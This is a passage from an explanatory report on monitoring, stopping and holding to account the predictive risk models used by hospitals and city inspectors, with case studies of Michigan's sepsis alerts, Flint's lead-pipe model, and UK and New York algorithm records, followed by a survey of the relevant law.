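*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care monitors its AI systems. Staff check whether each system is running properly, whether it is still accurate, and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. A monitoring plan lists the measures, when to review them, and who must do what if one changes. For a risk ranking, the plan could include these six measures.

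| Measure | How to measure it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Alert volume | Count flags per day and per 100 patients | Whether the flags are right |
| PPV | Check the outcomes of a fixed number of flagged cases each month | How many cases the model missed |
| Missed cases | Examine a random sample below the threshold | Problems that the examiner also misses |
| Overrides | Log every flag that staff reject and every listed site they skip, with the reason | Who was right, unless somebody checks the outcome |
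| Waits of the unflagged | Time each patient from arrival to examination, and each site from one inspection to the next | Whether the wait did any harm |
| Input data | Compare each input's average, range and share of blanks with the months before launch | Whether a change affects accuracy |

PPV can improve while a model gets worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model raises 66 flags and 18 are right. If it later raised only 20 flags and 10 were right, its PPV would rise from 27% to 50%, but it would find eight fewer cases. PPV is also hard to judge when staff act on the flags, since a patient treated in time can look like a false alarm. The reviewer should therefore record whether the patient needed attention when the model flagged them, as well as what happened later.

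Changes in input data sometimes have a technical cause, such as a new laboratory code that leaves a field blank. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, correcting such errors can be enough to restore a model's performance. Staff can check inputs for changes every day because they don't have to wait for outcomes. But Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, warns that indirect checks may miss changes that matter to patients, while direct checks need true outcomes that a hospital may not have.

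### Looking below the threshold

A hospital can count some of the model's misses from its records by looking up how many patients who went to intensive care had no alert. To count missed restaurant violations or undiagnosed illnesses, somebody has to examine cases the model did not flag.

Suppose a city inspects 300 of its 10,000 unflagged sites at random and finds serious violations at 6. The miss rate among unflagged sites is 6/300, or 2%, which suggests about 200 undetected cases. With so few violations in the sample, the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 1% to 4%, or about 100 to 400 cases.

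A model with a miss rate of 2% can miss far more than 2% of violations, because the miss rate is the share of unflagged sites that have violations. If inspectors found 300 violations at flagged sites, the model caught 300 out of about 500, a sensitivity of 60%. Using the ends of the interval for the miss rate, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 43% to 75%. Similarly, Tuttle and colleagues report that 98.5% of the stays left unflagged by the sepsis model at Tufts were free of sepsis, yet the model missed about 400 of the 1,049 cases.

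A sample of 300 is also too small to detect moderate changes from one year to the next. The city would need about 1,100 inspections in each year's sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4%. With 300 a year, it would have that chance only if the rate rose to about 7%.

Inspectors should not know which visits belong to the sample, for the same reason that they should not see risk scores. Even careful inspectors miss some violations. If they notice 70% of them, the true number of undetected cases is about 290 rather than 200.

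*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* warns of an additional problem in hospitals. A model may give a patient a low score simply because the patient has had few tests, and the reassuring score may then delay testing further. Anyone who later reads the file will find little wrong, because it contains few test results. For at least part of the sample, a nurse should examine the patient instead of relying on the file.

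### How many hospitals monitor their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive models in their record systems in 2024. Of those hospitals, 79% monitored at least some of their models after launch, but only 58% monitored all or most of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that said they did no monitoring. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, so in many hospitals the results of any monitoring may not be reaching senior managers.

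The true figures could well be lower. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that the nonresponding hospitals were more often small, rural and independent. Both teams adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for a hospital's reluctance to answer questions about monitoring it doesn't do. Huang and colleagues also arrive at 58%, but they used the same survey, so their result is not independent confirmation.

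The survey's definition of local monitoring is fairly loose. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the question covered evaluation with data from the respondent's "hospital or health system". A hospital could therefore answer yes based on results pooled across its whole group, even though Epic's first sepsis model performed very differently across nine hospitals in one study. The published results also don't separate hospitals that count alerts from those that check outcomes. The 2023 survey had no question about monitoring, so the surveys don't yet show a trend.

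*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after launch. Okunola writes that regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline.

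### Michigan pauses its sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The table compares the weeks that began 21 days before and 21 days after each system's first case.

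| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. Their absence explains at most about half of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 and only patients without alerts had left, the share would have risen to 14% instead of the actual 21%.

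The rest of the rise came from extra alerts. These may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. They note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched, and that hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, so those responses may not suit patients with COVID-19.

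The pause seems reasonable on those grounds, but some patients with bacterial sepsis presumably went without a warning, and the alert count could not show how many. A hospital can keep the model scoring patients silently and have someone review a sample of the alerts it would have sent. Within days, that would give a rough idea of how many real cases the pause affects.

### Flint sets its pipe model aside

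The lead in Flint's drinking water came largely from service lines corroded by badly treated river water after the city changed its supply in 2014. The city had to find these lines before it could replace them, but its records were incomplete and often wrong. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that estimated the probability that each home had a lead or galvanised steel pipe. The most useful predictors were the home's age, value and location. The model's AUROC was about 0.94 on homes held back from training.

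The early data were badly skewed because crews had dug where they expected lead. They found it in the public section of the pipe at 165 of the first 171 homes. In late 2016 the researchers estimated from the dig results and city records that between 20,600 and 37,100 homes needed new pipes. The city eventually found about 13,000, although vacant homes may account for part of the difference. To get a fairer sample, the researchers urged the city to check other homes with a hydrovac, a truck that exposes a pipe using water jets and a vacuum. Each hydrovac check cost as little as $250, compared with $2,500 for a full excavation that found copper.

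In 2018 a new contractor took over and stopped using the model's predictions. The figures below come from Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019).

| Period and area | Homes checked | Homes with pipes to replace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city, to the end of 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5% |
| Whole city, 2018 to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 14.9% |
| Fifth Ward, January to August 2018 | 163 | 156 | 95.7% |
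| Second Ward, January to August 2018 | 1,220 | 46 | 3.8% |

The ward figures show that crews had not simply run out of lead to find. The model predicted that about 80% of digs in the Fifth Ward would find lead, but crews dug less there than in any other ward. They dug most in the two wards where the model predicted the least lead.

The contractor, the engineering firm AECOM, had signed its $5 million contract on 28 December 2017, after the previous team's contract had ended, so the two teams' work never overlapped. AECOM's project manager told the reporter that the firm had only a heat map of the city. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, said his team had offered a probability for every address, and according to a court declaration, the manager did not answer five emails from him.

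City officials stopped using the model partly because they wanted work in every ward, so that no council member could ask why theirs had none. In mid-2018, crews found lead in pipes that had seemed to be copper. A hydrovac's smaller hole could hide the lead, so Mayor Karen Weaver switched to full excavations. She also had crews dig at every house in the chosen areas, because residents complained when a neighbour's pipe was done and theirs wasn't. The project manager said residents would not trust a computer model, but at least one resident, Arthur Woodson, told a council meeting that the city "should've been using the model", according to Water Online (2019).

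These reasons justify checking every home eventually, but not checking the Second Ward before the Fifth. Any sensible order, even one based only on the age of the houses, would have sent more crews to the Fifth Ward. The fall in the success rate therefore reflects the loss of targeting in general as much as the loss of this model. Abernethy and colleagues write that their model had less influence on which homes crews chose for replacement than on which they inspected by hydrovac.

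The digging in the Second Ward also accidentally tested the model below the threshold. It confirmed that lead was rare there, but 46 homes needed new pipes. Although the model may have given some of them high scores, skipping the whole ward because of low scores would have left those families with lead pipes.

### How the programme ended

NRDC objected to the new approach in court on behalf of Concerned Pastors for Social Action, a community group that had sued the city, and the state said it would suspend payments. Michigan Public (2019) reported that the researchers were working with the city again by April 2019, though the mayor still wanted to excavate every line.

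The work finished on 31 July 2026. WVPE's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that crews had dug at about 31,930 addresses. They replaced 11,600 lead lines, cut and capped another 1,380, and found copper at 18,950 homes. The city cut off the water at properties whose owners refused an inspection, though it is unclear how many. Owners who want their water back must pay for the inspection and any new pipe.

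Two of the researchers' estimates can be checked against these totals. The University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* says the modelling put the share of lead lines at close to 40%, although records suggested 10% to 20%. The final share was 41%. Schwartz also estimated in a court filing that 4,964 to 6,119 hazardous lines remained in the city. The final total implies that about 5,200 were left in mid-December 2018.

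Keeping the 2017 method could have removed most of the remaining lead during 2018, which seems more realistic than Route Fifty's suggestion that it might have removed nearly all of it. Crews made enough visits, since they checked 10,531 homes that year and, by the final count, about 6,750 lead lines remained at the start of it. But replacing a pipe takes longer than finding copper and filling the hole, and some owners would have refused.

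The lost year explains only part of the delay. The activist Melissa Mays, who helped lead the lawsuit, says the programme was originally due to finish in 2020. In NBC Palm Springs' *Flint Replaces All Active Lead Water Lines After Decade-Long Effort* (2026), she also blames a change of engineering firms in 2020 and trouble getting access to private property.

### A rule for stopping

Michigan paused a model without knowing how accurate its alerts were, and Flint dropped one without checking whether the replacement was better. Keeping a model out of habit would be just as unjustified. An organisation can avoid these mistakes by deciding in advance what evidence would make it stop using a model. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends clearly defining failure and planning how to remove a failing system safely.

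The limits have to allow for chance. Suppose 20% of a hospital's alerts are normally right and a nurse reviews 100 of them each month. If nothing has changed, fewer than 15 will be right in about one month in 12, and fewer than 12 in about one month in 80. If only 10% are now right, fewer than 12 will be right in seven months in 10. The hospital could therefore investigate when the number falls below 15 and pause the alerts when it falls below 12.

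If the six measures varied independently and the hospital set equally strict limits on all of them, it would pause a working model about once a year. Crossing most of these limits should therefore lead to an investigation before any pause. Dolin and colleagues make a related argument for formal statistical tests, with separate tests for changes in the data and for declining accuracy.

Workload needs its own limit, because too many alerts can be a reason to pause even if they are accurate. At the 24 hospitals, alerts first rose more than 25% above their usual level in the fourth week after the first COVID-19 case, about when Michigan acted. A written limit would not have prompted action much sooner than the nurses' complaints did, but it would also work where nurses don't complain or managers don't listen. A written limit would have helped Flint more. If the city had agreed to review its method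 whenever fewer than half of 100 digs found lead, the new approach could have triggered a review within a week or two, since crews averaged over 100 digs a week.

A poor result justifies dropping a model only if the alternative is better. In the earlier example of a city with 300 visits, inspectors find violations at 28% of the restaurants the model picks and 25% of those picked by a simple rule based on the last inspection. If the model's figure drops to 20%, the rule may be the better choice, or restaurants may have become cleaner and the rule's figure may have dropped too. The city can find out which is true by always using the rule to choose some of its visits.

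One named person on each shift should be able to switch the alerts off immediately and explain the decision afterwards. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive models make more than one person or group accountable for evaluating them, most often a committee. A committee may work well for deciding whether to retire a model, but it can't respond when the model sends too many alerts in the middle of the night.

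Staff also need to know what to do once the model is off. A ward could go back to a points score that nurses work out from vital signs, with fixed times for checking every patient. An inspection department could visit overdue sites first, then those with the most past violations. Staff should practise this, because nurses who have relied on alerts for years may be out of the habit of checking without them. A hospital could hide the alerts on one ward for a planned shift while a nurse elsewhere watches the scores and calls the ward if a patient is in obvious danger. Comparing the hidden scores with what ward staff noticed would also show how much the alerts help.

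Switching the model back on should also require evidence. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of software for examining tissue samples, recommends finding the cause of a problem before deciding whether to retrain the model, and retesting before reactivation if a change warrants it. It also calls for a way to return to the previous version if an update fails.

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring takes time and money that some hospitals don't have. For systems that nobody can monitor, *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* suggests a "sunset" clause, under which a licence runs out after a short period unless the system passes a new evaluation. A small hospital could likewise give each model an expiry date. Unless somebody had shown by then that the model still worked, it would switch off and staff would go back to the routine they had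 practised.

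## Accountability through named decision-makers, public records, law and audit

An appeal normally needs a decision and a person who made it. Ranking patients or inspections seldom produces either, because nobody formally refuses the patient who waits or the building that goes uninspected. By contrast, when a hospital switches a model off, somebody makes a decision that others can question.

Software can make it even harder for a tenant to name the person who chose to leave a building uninspected. New York's fire department schedules inspections with a system called FIRES. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Development and Implementation*, published in January 2025, found that if a supervisor takes no action on a proposed inspection for 45 days, FIRES cancels it and does not automatically reschedule it.

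The decisions that somebody can be asked to justify come earlier, when people buy the model, set the threshold and decide how many staff to employ.

### Dividing responsibility

This invented example uses the earlier ward population, in which 30 patients are deteriorating. A vendor advertises a model with 80% sensitivity. The hospital buys it without testing it locally, and its sensitivity there turns out to be 60%.

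| Who | What they did | Patients found | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Built the model and stated its sensitivity as 80% | 24 | 6 |
| Executive who adopted it | Relied on the vendor's figure | 18 | 6 |
| Committee that set the threshold | Raised it to match the time nurses have | 15 | 3 |
| Nurses and physicians | Dismissed or did not reach three correct flags | 12 | 3 |

Anyone complaining about one of the 18 missed patients would probably blame the nurse who was on the ward that day, but the staff who answer alerts account for only three of the misses. The hospital accepted the first six when it bought a model with a stated sensitivity of 80%. The executive has to explain the next six, and so does the vendor if its own test was misleading. The committee's three may be entirely justified, since nurses had time for only 50 examinations a day. In that case, whoever sets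 the budget has to explain why there were not more nurses.

### The Food Standards Agency's public record

The UK government has a standard form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The Food Standards Agency was one of the first to complete it. The agency runs the scheme that rates food businesses in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from 0 to 5 for hygiene, and local councils carry out the inspections. During the pandemic, the number of new businesses waiting for a first inspection grew, and the agency paid the company Cognizant to build a model that would help councils decide which businesses to inspect first.

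The Food Standards Agency's published record for this model, *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, clearly states the model's purpose, which is to predict the rating a business will get at its first inspection and the probability that it complies with hygiene rules. Because these businesses have no inspection history, the model uses about 120 other facts, including the type and size of the business, its opening hours, the council's average rating, and the population and economy of the area according to the 2011 census.

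The agency named a senior official, Julie Pierce, as the responsible owner, which is more than most public bodies do. But her role did not cover decisions about individual cafés. Councils could choose whether to use the tool, and their own officers would decide the order of visits. The record lists nobody at any council, so a café owner in Ealing could not use it to find out who had put other businesses first.

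In the record, the agency tells councils never to use the predictions alone. Officers are supposed to combine them with local knowledge, and only an inspection can produce a rating. The agency provided a user guide but no training. It reports that it considered no alternative without an algorithm, although it lists the factors councils already used to sort businesses, such as the type of food and whether they serve vulnerable groups. A points system built from those factors would have been an obvious comparison, because simple rules did well in Boston and Santa Clara County.

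The agency lists four risks:

- Some businesses are registered at private homes, so their addresses may be personal information.
- The model may consistently underrate certain types of business.
- Inspectors who see a predicted rating may judge the business differently.
- Officers may rely on the model too much, or too little.

The agency planned to check the model for bias with software that compares accuracy between groups. Its plan for the risk that predictions would influence inspectors was weaker. It relied on discussions with specialists and on the impact assessments, and did not propose hiding the predictions from the officers who carry out the visits. The agency kept the impact assessments confidential, so outsiders could not check how it had weighed any of these risks.

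The record contains a good deal about how the agency built the model but almost nothing about how well it worked. It has no accuracy figures, nor does it include how many inspections councils could carry out or how many unhygienic businesses the model would probably place near the back of the queue.

### An appeal against the rating only

The agency says the model does not change the inspection, so a business that disagrees with its rating can use the existing appeal process. That seems reasonable for the rating, although the agency also lists the risk that predictions will influence inspectors. Businesses have no way to challenge their place in the inspection queue.

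In Chicago, the owner of a restaurant ranked low for inspection is usually happy to be left alone, but a new British café has no hygiene rating until an inspector visits, so its owner may want an early inspection. If the model predicted a 5, the top rating, the café could wait longest for the visit it needs to display that rating. An unhygienic café wrongly predicted to score 5 would wait just as long, and its customers would have no rating to warn them and nothing to appeal against.

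A right to request a check suits people in a queue better than a right to appeal, because they do not have to identify a decision or prove that it was wrong. English hospitals have begun to offer something similar under Martha's Rule, which lets patients and families ask a separate critical care team for an urgent review if they are worried that a patient is getting worse. The request does not depend on a risk score. A council could similarly accept inspection requests from new businesses, although it would need to limit how many jumped the queue.

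### A record of a tool that councils never adopted

The agency first published the record in July 2022 and republished it on 29 February 2024. The 2024 version describes a tool in testing. One part gives the position in February 2022, when a pilot was planned for April, while another part states that the pilot has started. The agency promised to update the record with the pilot's results, but the 2024 version contains none.

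By then the Food Standards Agency had decided not to put the tool into live use. Its June 2023 record, *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*, attributed the decision to "multiple reasons and competing priorities" and said the agency had not fully tested how people could contest the results. The agency's summary page for the record still describes the tool in the present tense and does not mention the decision.

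*Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned*, a blog post by aodhanlutetiae based on freedom of information requests, gives a fuller account. Fifteen councils took part in a six-week pilot in 2022, which cost £100,000. Many councils then found their own ways to deal with the backlog. The agency also had ethical concerns that data on local populations and types of food could bias the model against certain businesses.

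The documents released to the blogger show that the census data included residents' countries of birth, passports and languages. The model also appears to have used data from another source on whether a business served Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian food. The public record mentions "demographics of area" but not cuisine. A restaurant owner who read only that record would not have known about the input most likely to worry them, given evidence from the United States that complaints can be biased against Asian restaurants.

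Stopping the project was probably right, and the agency deserves credit for publishing as much as it did. But anyone who relied on the record in 2024 would have thought councils were still testing the model. A transparency record needs a dated status line and a named person who must update it when the tool starts, pauses or stops.

### New York's fire department

In New York, by contrast, a system is in daily use, but the public can learn only part of what it would need to judge it. City agencies must report their algorithmic tools every year. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) includes ALARM, a fire department model that has helped schedule inspections by fire companies since November 2019.

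ALARM covers about 330,000 buildings. One part estimates the probability that a fire will start, using past incidents, the characteristics of the housing and calls to the city's 311 line for complaints and requests. A second part estimates how likely a fire is to injure or kill someone, using inputs that include nearby felony crimes. The department combines the two into a score from 1 (highest risk) to 9. Among buildings with the same score, it puts those with more residents first. The department is unusually open about how it weighs harm, because anyone can see that it counts the danger to people as well as the chance of fire.

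A fire official told a city council hearing that more than 350 fire companies have the ranking on their computers and that it changes monthly (citymeetings.nyc, *How do the FDNY and HPD collaborate to prioritize building inspections?*). Companies also respond to complaints and carry out other inspections. The housing department sends the fire department about 5 million data entries, but the fire department was wary of adding them to its model. A building that the housing department has flagged gets priority if it already ranks high.

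An earlier version of the system considered the date of the last inspection and past violations, according to Route Fifty's *How FDNY uses analytics to find potential fire traps* (2013). Neither appears in the current entry. If ALARM leaves out the inspection date, a low-scoring building does not move up the list however long it waits, unless the department has a separate rule for overdue buildings.

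The city also publishes the date and location of each risk-based inspection by fire companies in NYC Open Data's *Risk Based Inspections (RBIS)*, so tenants can check whether a crew has visited their building. But without the risk scores, outsiders cannot tell whether companies followed the ranking.

The city's entry gives no accuracy figures for ALARM, and no independent evaluation appears to have been published. The department trains the part that predicts fires on 99% of five years of incident data, which leaves 1% for testing. It could run a better test with little effort by comparing each month's scores with the fires that followed. By contrast, The Lab @ DC published its trial of Washington's fire model even though the lists had not helped inspectors find more violations, and Chicago released the code and data for its restaurant model, so outsiders could review it.

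Even a published test may leave out a figure needed to judge the model. Route Fifty's *How AI helps predict fire risk* (2020) reports that Carnegie Mellon University re-evaluated Pittsburgh's model six months after its launch in 2018. There had been about 45 fires, a third of them in buildings that the model had ranked as high-risk. The article doesn't give the share of all buildings ranked as high-risk. If it was 10%, those buildings had over three times their share of fires, but if it was a third, the ranking was no better than chance.

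### What New York's auditors found

The January 2025 audit examined FIRES, not ALARM, so it does not fill the gap. It does show that inspections depend on staff decisions and staffing levels as well as on the software's list. Supervisors have to edit the lists that FIRES proposes, using staff calendars kept elsewhere and their own knowledge of each job. Each inspection unit also decides whether and how much to use the automatic scheduling. In May 2024, 49,834 annual inspections were overdue, and officials estimated that they needed about 30% more inspectors to clear the backlog and keep up. A public record that described only the model would not have revealed this backlog or the staff shortage, neither of which an accurate ranking would have changed.

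The same city report has a fuller entry for a model that New York's child welfare agency uses to choose which of its investigations a quality team should review. The entry includes the team's capacity, about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, so a reader can work out that about 94% get no extra review. According to the entry, neither the reviewers nor the original investigators see the scores.

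New York City agencies reported 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. The list includes both Adobe Photoshop and ChatGPT and the model that ranks buildings by fire risk, so the total is a poor measure of how well the city oversees the most important tools. In August 2026 the state comptroller published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of the city's use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory and no formal process for public concerns. Agencies decided for themselves what to report, and some risk assessments were voluntary. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

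The law required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess the tools and take complaints from the public. That summer, City Hall said it had budgeted six positions, but it had announced nothing further. With six positions for 86 tools, the office would do well to start with the models used to decide who gets a visit or a service.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers the ranking of patients much more clearly than the ranking of inspection sites. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including patient triage in emergency healthcare. Medical devices are also high-risk under Annex I if an outside body must approve them before sale. EU device law generally requires that approval for software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions, so a model that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate would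 usually be high-risk.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, amended the EU AI Act and gave hospitals more time to prepare than they expected. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the main duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A triage tool that is also a medical device could qualify under both, so its classification may change the deadline by eight months.

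The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should help settle such cases, but they are a non-binding consultation draft. The amended Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lets the EU limit some duties for products whose safety laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules.

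Once the duties apply, a hospital using a high-risk triage system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell patients that it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Patients also have a right to an explanation of any decision that is based on an Annex III system and significantly affects them. To use this right, a patient who waited without being flagged would first have to persuade someone that not flagging them was a decision.

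Annex III does not mention ranking restaurants or buildings for inspection. Its law enforcement entries concern crime and individual people, not hygiene or fire codes. A model like the Food Standards Agency's would therefore probably not be high-risk even in an EU country. The status of models for water pipes is less clear, because Annex III covers "safety components" in the water supply. A model that only helps plan repairs does not control the supply, so it probably falls outside the Act's main duties too.

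### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, oversight of a hospital's model depends first on whether it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely mainly on the software. Those conditions are hard to meet when a model with 97 variables issues an urgent alert. The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device. In January 2026, the agency relaxed parts of the guidance, notably for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

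Since January 2025, another federal rule has required companies that sell certified health-record software to give customers details of the predictive tools they supply, including the intended use, the training data and the results of tests for accuracy and fairness. Hospitals receive this information, but patients do not. It describes the vendor's product and doesn't cover how a hospital uses it, such as what threshold the hospital chose or how many nurses answer the alerts. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed to repeal these requirements. They stay in force unless a final rule removes them, so a hospital that is buying a model should check whether that has happened. The hospital can also require the same information in its contract, which a repeal would not affect.

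A separate rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bans discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, hospitals that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity but left this part in place.

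The duty to search has a gap, because a tool can be racially biased without using race as an input. A hospital that looked only for tools that use race would have missed the cost-predicting software described earlier, the best-known case of racial bias in the field. The general ban still applies to such a tool, but the hospital would have to compare results between groups to discover the bias.

No federal rule of this kind covers a city's list of restaurants or buildings to inspect. Local laws such as New York's reporting requirement provide some oversight.

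British public bodies have a duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their work affects different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not checking whether its facial recognition software was biased. A council that ranked restaurants using cuisine or residents' countries of birth would also face the question of whether it had checked for bias. UK data protection law limits significant decisions about people made by software alone, but it would seldom apply to food inspections, since officers make the final choice and many food businesses are companies rather than individuals.

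The UK has not changed its food law to address AI. The FSA Science Council's *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* concluded that existing food safety regulations were adequate for currently known AI systems, but left open whether liability rules might need attention later.

### An ignored alert, a missed case and an uninspected building

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the other side owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm. Courts have decided few cases about risk rankings, so how they would apply these tests is partly a guess.

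An ignored alert looks damning afterwards because the court knows it was real, but the clinician saw it among many others. In the two county emergency departments described earlier, about 12 in 13 sepsis alerts were false, and a reasonable physician might not have responded to each one immediately. Ignoring an alert is harder to defend where hospital policy requires a bedside check than where it only suggests one. If managers did nothing despite knowing that staff ignored most alerts, the stronger claim may be against the hospital.

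The lack of a flag is a poor defence for a clinician who missed obvious symptoms, because clinicians have a duty to examine patients properly whatever the model predicts. The patient might also argue that the hospital set the threshold too high. A rough test in American law, proposed by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, resembles the harm-based rule. Under this test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. But courts in medical cases rarely do this calculation, and usually ask what competent professionals would have done. A hospital that recorded its reasons for a threshold can at least show that it considered the question.

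Causation may be the hardest part to prove. In the earlier four-patient example, patient B has an unnoticed infection, and a visit would lower the risk of death from 40% to 25%. If nobody visits and B dies, the chance that a visit would have prevented the death is 15 in 40, or 37.5%. English courts generally require more than 50%, so on these figures alone the claim would fail. Patient D is taking two dangerous drugs together, and a visit would lower the risk of death from 15% to 5%. A visit would have prevented two-thirds of such deaths, so that claim could succeed, even though visiting B does more good on average. Some American states avoid this result by compensating patients for a lost chance of survival.

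A vendor might be liable if the product was defective, but missing some cases does not make a product defective if the vendor stated its limits honestly. A new EU directive treats software as a product for liability purposes and will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

People harmed in an uninspected building have the weakest claims against public bodies, and are more likely to sue the building's owner. Public bodies often have no duty to protect a particular person from a danger that somebody else created. Illinois law, for example, generally protects local governments from liability for failing to inspect property they do not own. A high risk score on file would show that the city knew about the danger, but knowledge alone would not usually create a duty. That could change if the public body gave a specific assurance, such as telling a family that their lead pipe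 was safe.

Audits and public records matter more for inspections than for hospitals, because the courts offer little recourse to people whose building or restaurant was ranked low for inspection.

### A one-page record

A hospital or city could put most of what outsiders need on one page. The example below is for a fictional hospital with 1,000 ward patients, about 30 of whom deteriorate each day. It uses the higher of the two thresholds compared earlier.

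| Entry | Northfield Hospital ward ranking |
|---|---|
| Status | In use since 2 March 2026. Entry last checked on 1 October 2026. |
| Purpose | To choose which patients get an extra examination. The score does not determine treatment. |
| Target | Death or unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours |
| Data | Vital signs, blood results and age. No doctors' orders. |
| Threshold and reasons | A score of 62, which produces about 49 alerts a day. A score of 55 would find three more cases a day but require about 67 examinations. |
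| Capacity | 50 extra examinations a day. Alerts exceed this on about two days in five, when the site manager calls in another nurse. |
| Expected misses | 15 of the 30 patients who deteriorate each day. Another 34 patients will have an examination they did not need. |
| Owner | Dr Helen Marsh, deputy medical director, sets the threshold. The site manager on duty can switch the alerts off. |
| Override log | September 2026: 1,470 alerts, of which staff dismissed 150 without an examination. Nine of those 150 patients deteriorated within a day. |
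| Checks below the threshold | An audit nurse examines five randomly chosen unflagged patients a day. |
| Asking for a check | Any patient, relative or member of staff can phone for an examination, whatever the score. |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if results cross the limits for a pause. The alerts switch off on that date unless Dr Marsh renews them. |

The override entry's figure of nine in 150 is 6%, slightly above the 5% limit for dismissed flags under the earlier 19-to-1 weighting. A difference of one or two patients could be chance, so Dr Marsh might read the nine files before changing the rules.

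A hospital's lawyers are more likely to want the entry on expected misses removed than any other, because the family of a missed patient could quote it in court. But the page also shows that the hospital knew the limit, chose the threshold for a stated reason and offered another way to get help. The family can learn from it that three more patients a day could be found with about 18 more examinations, and whom to ask why the hospital has not hired the staff to do them.
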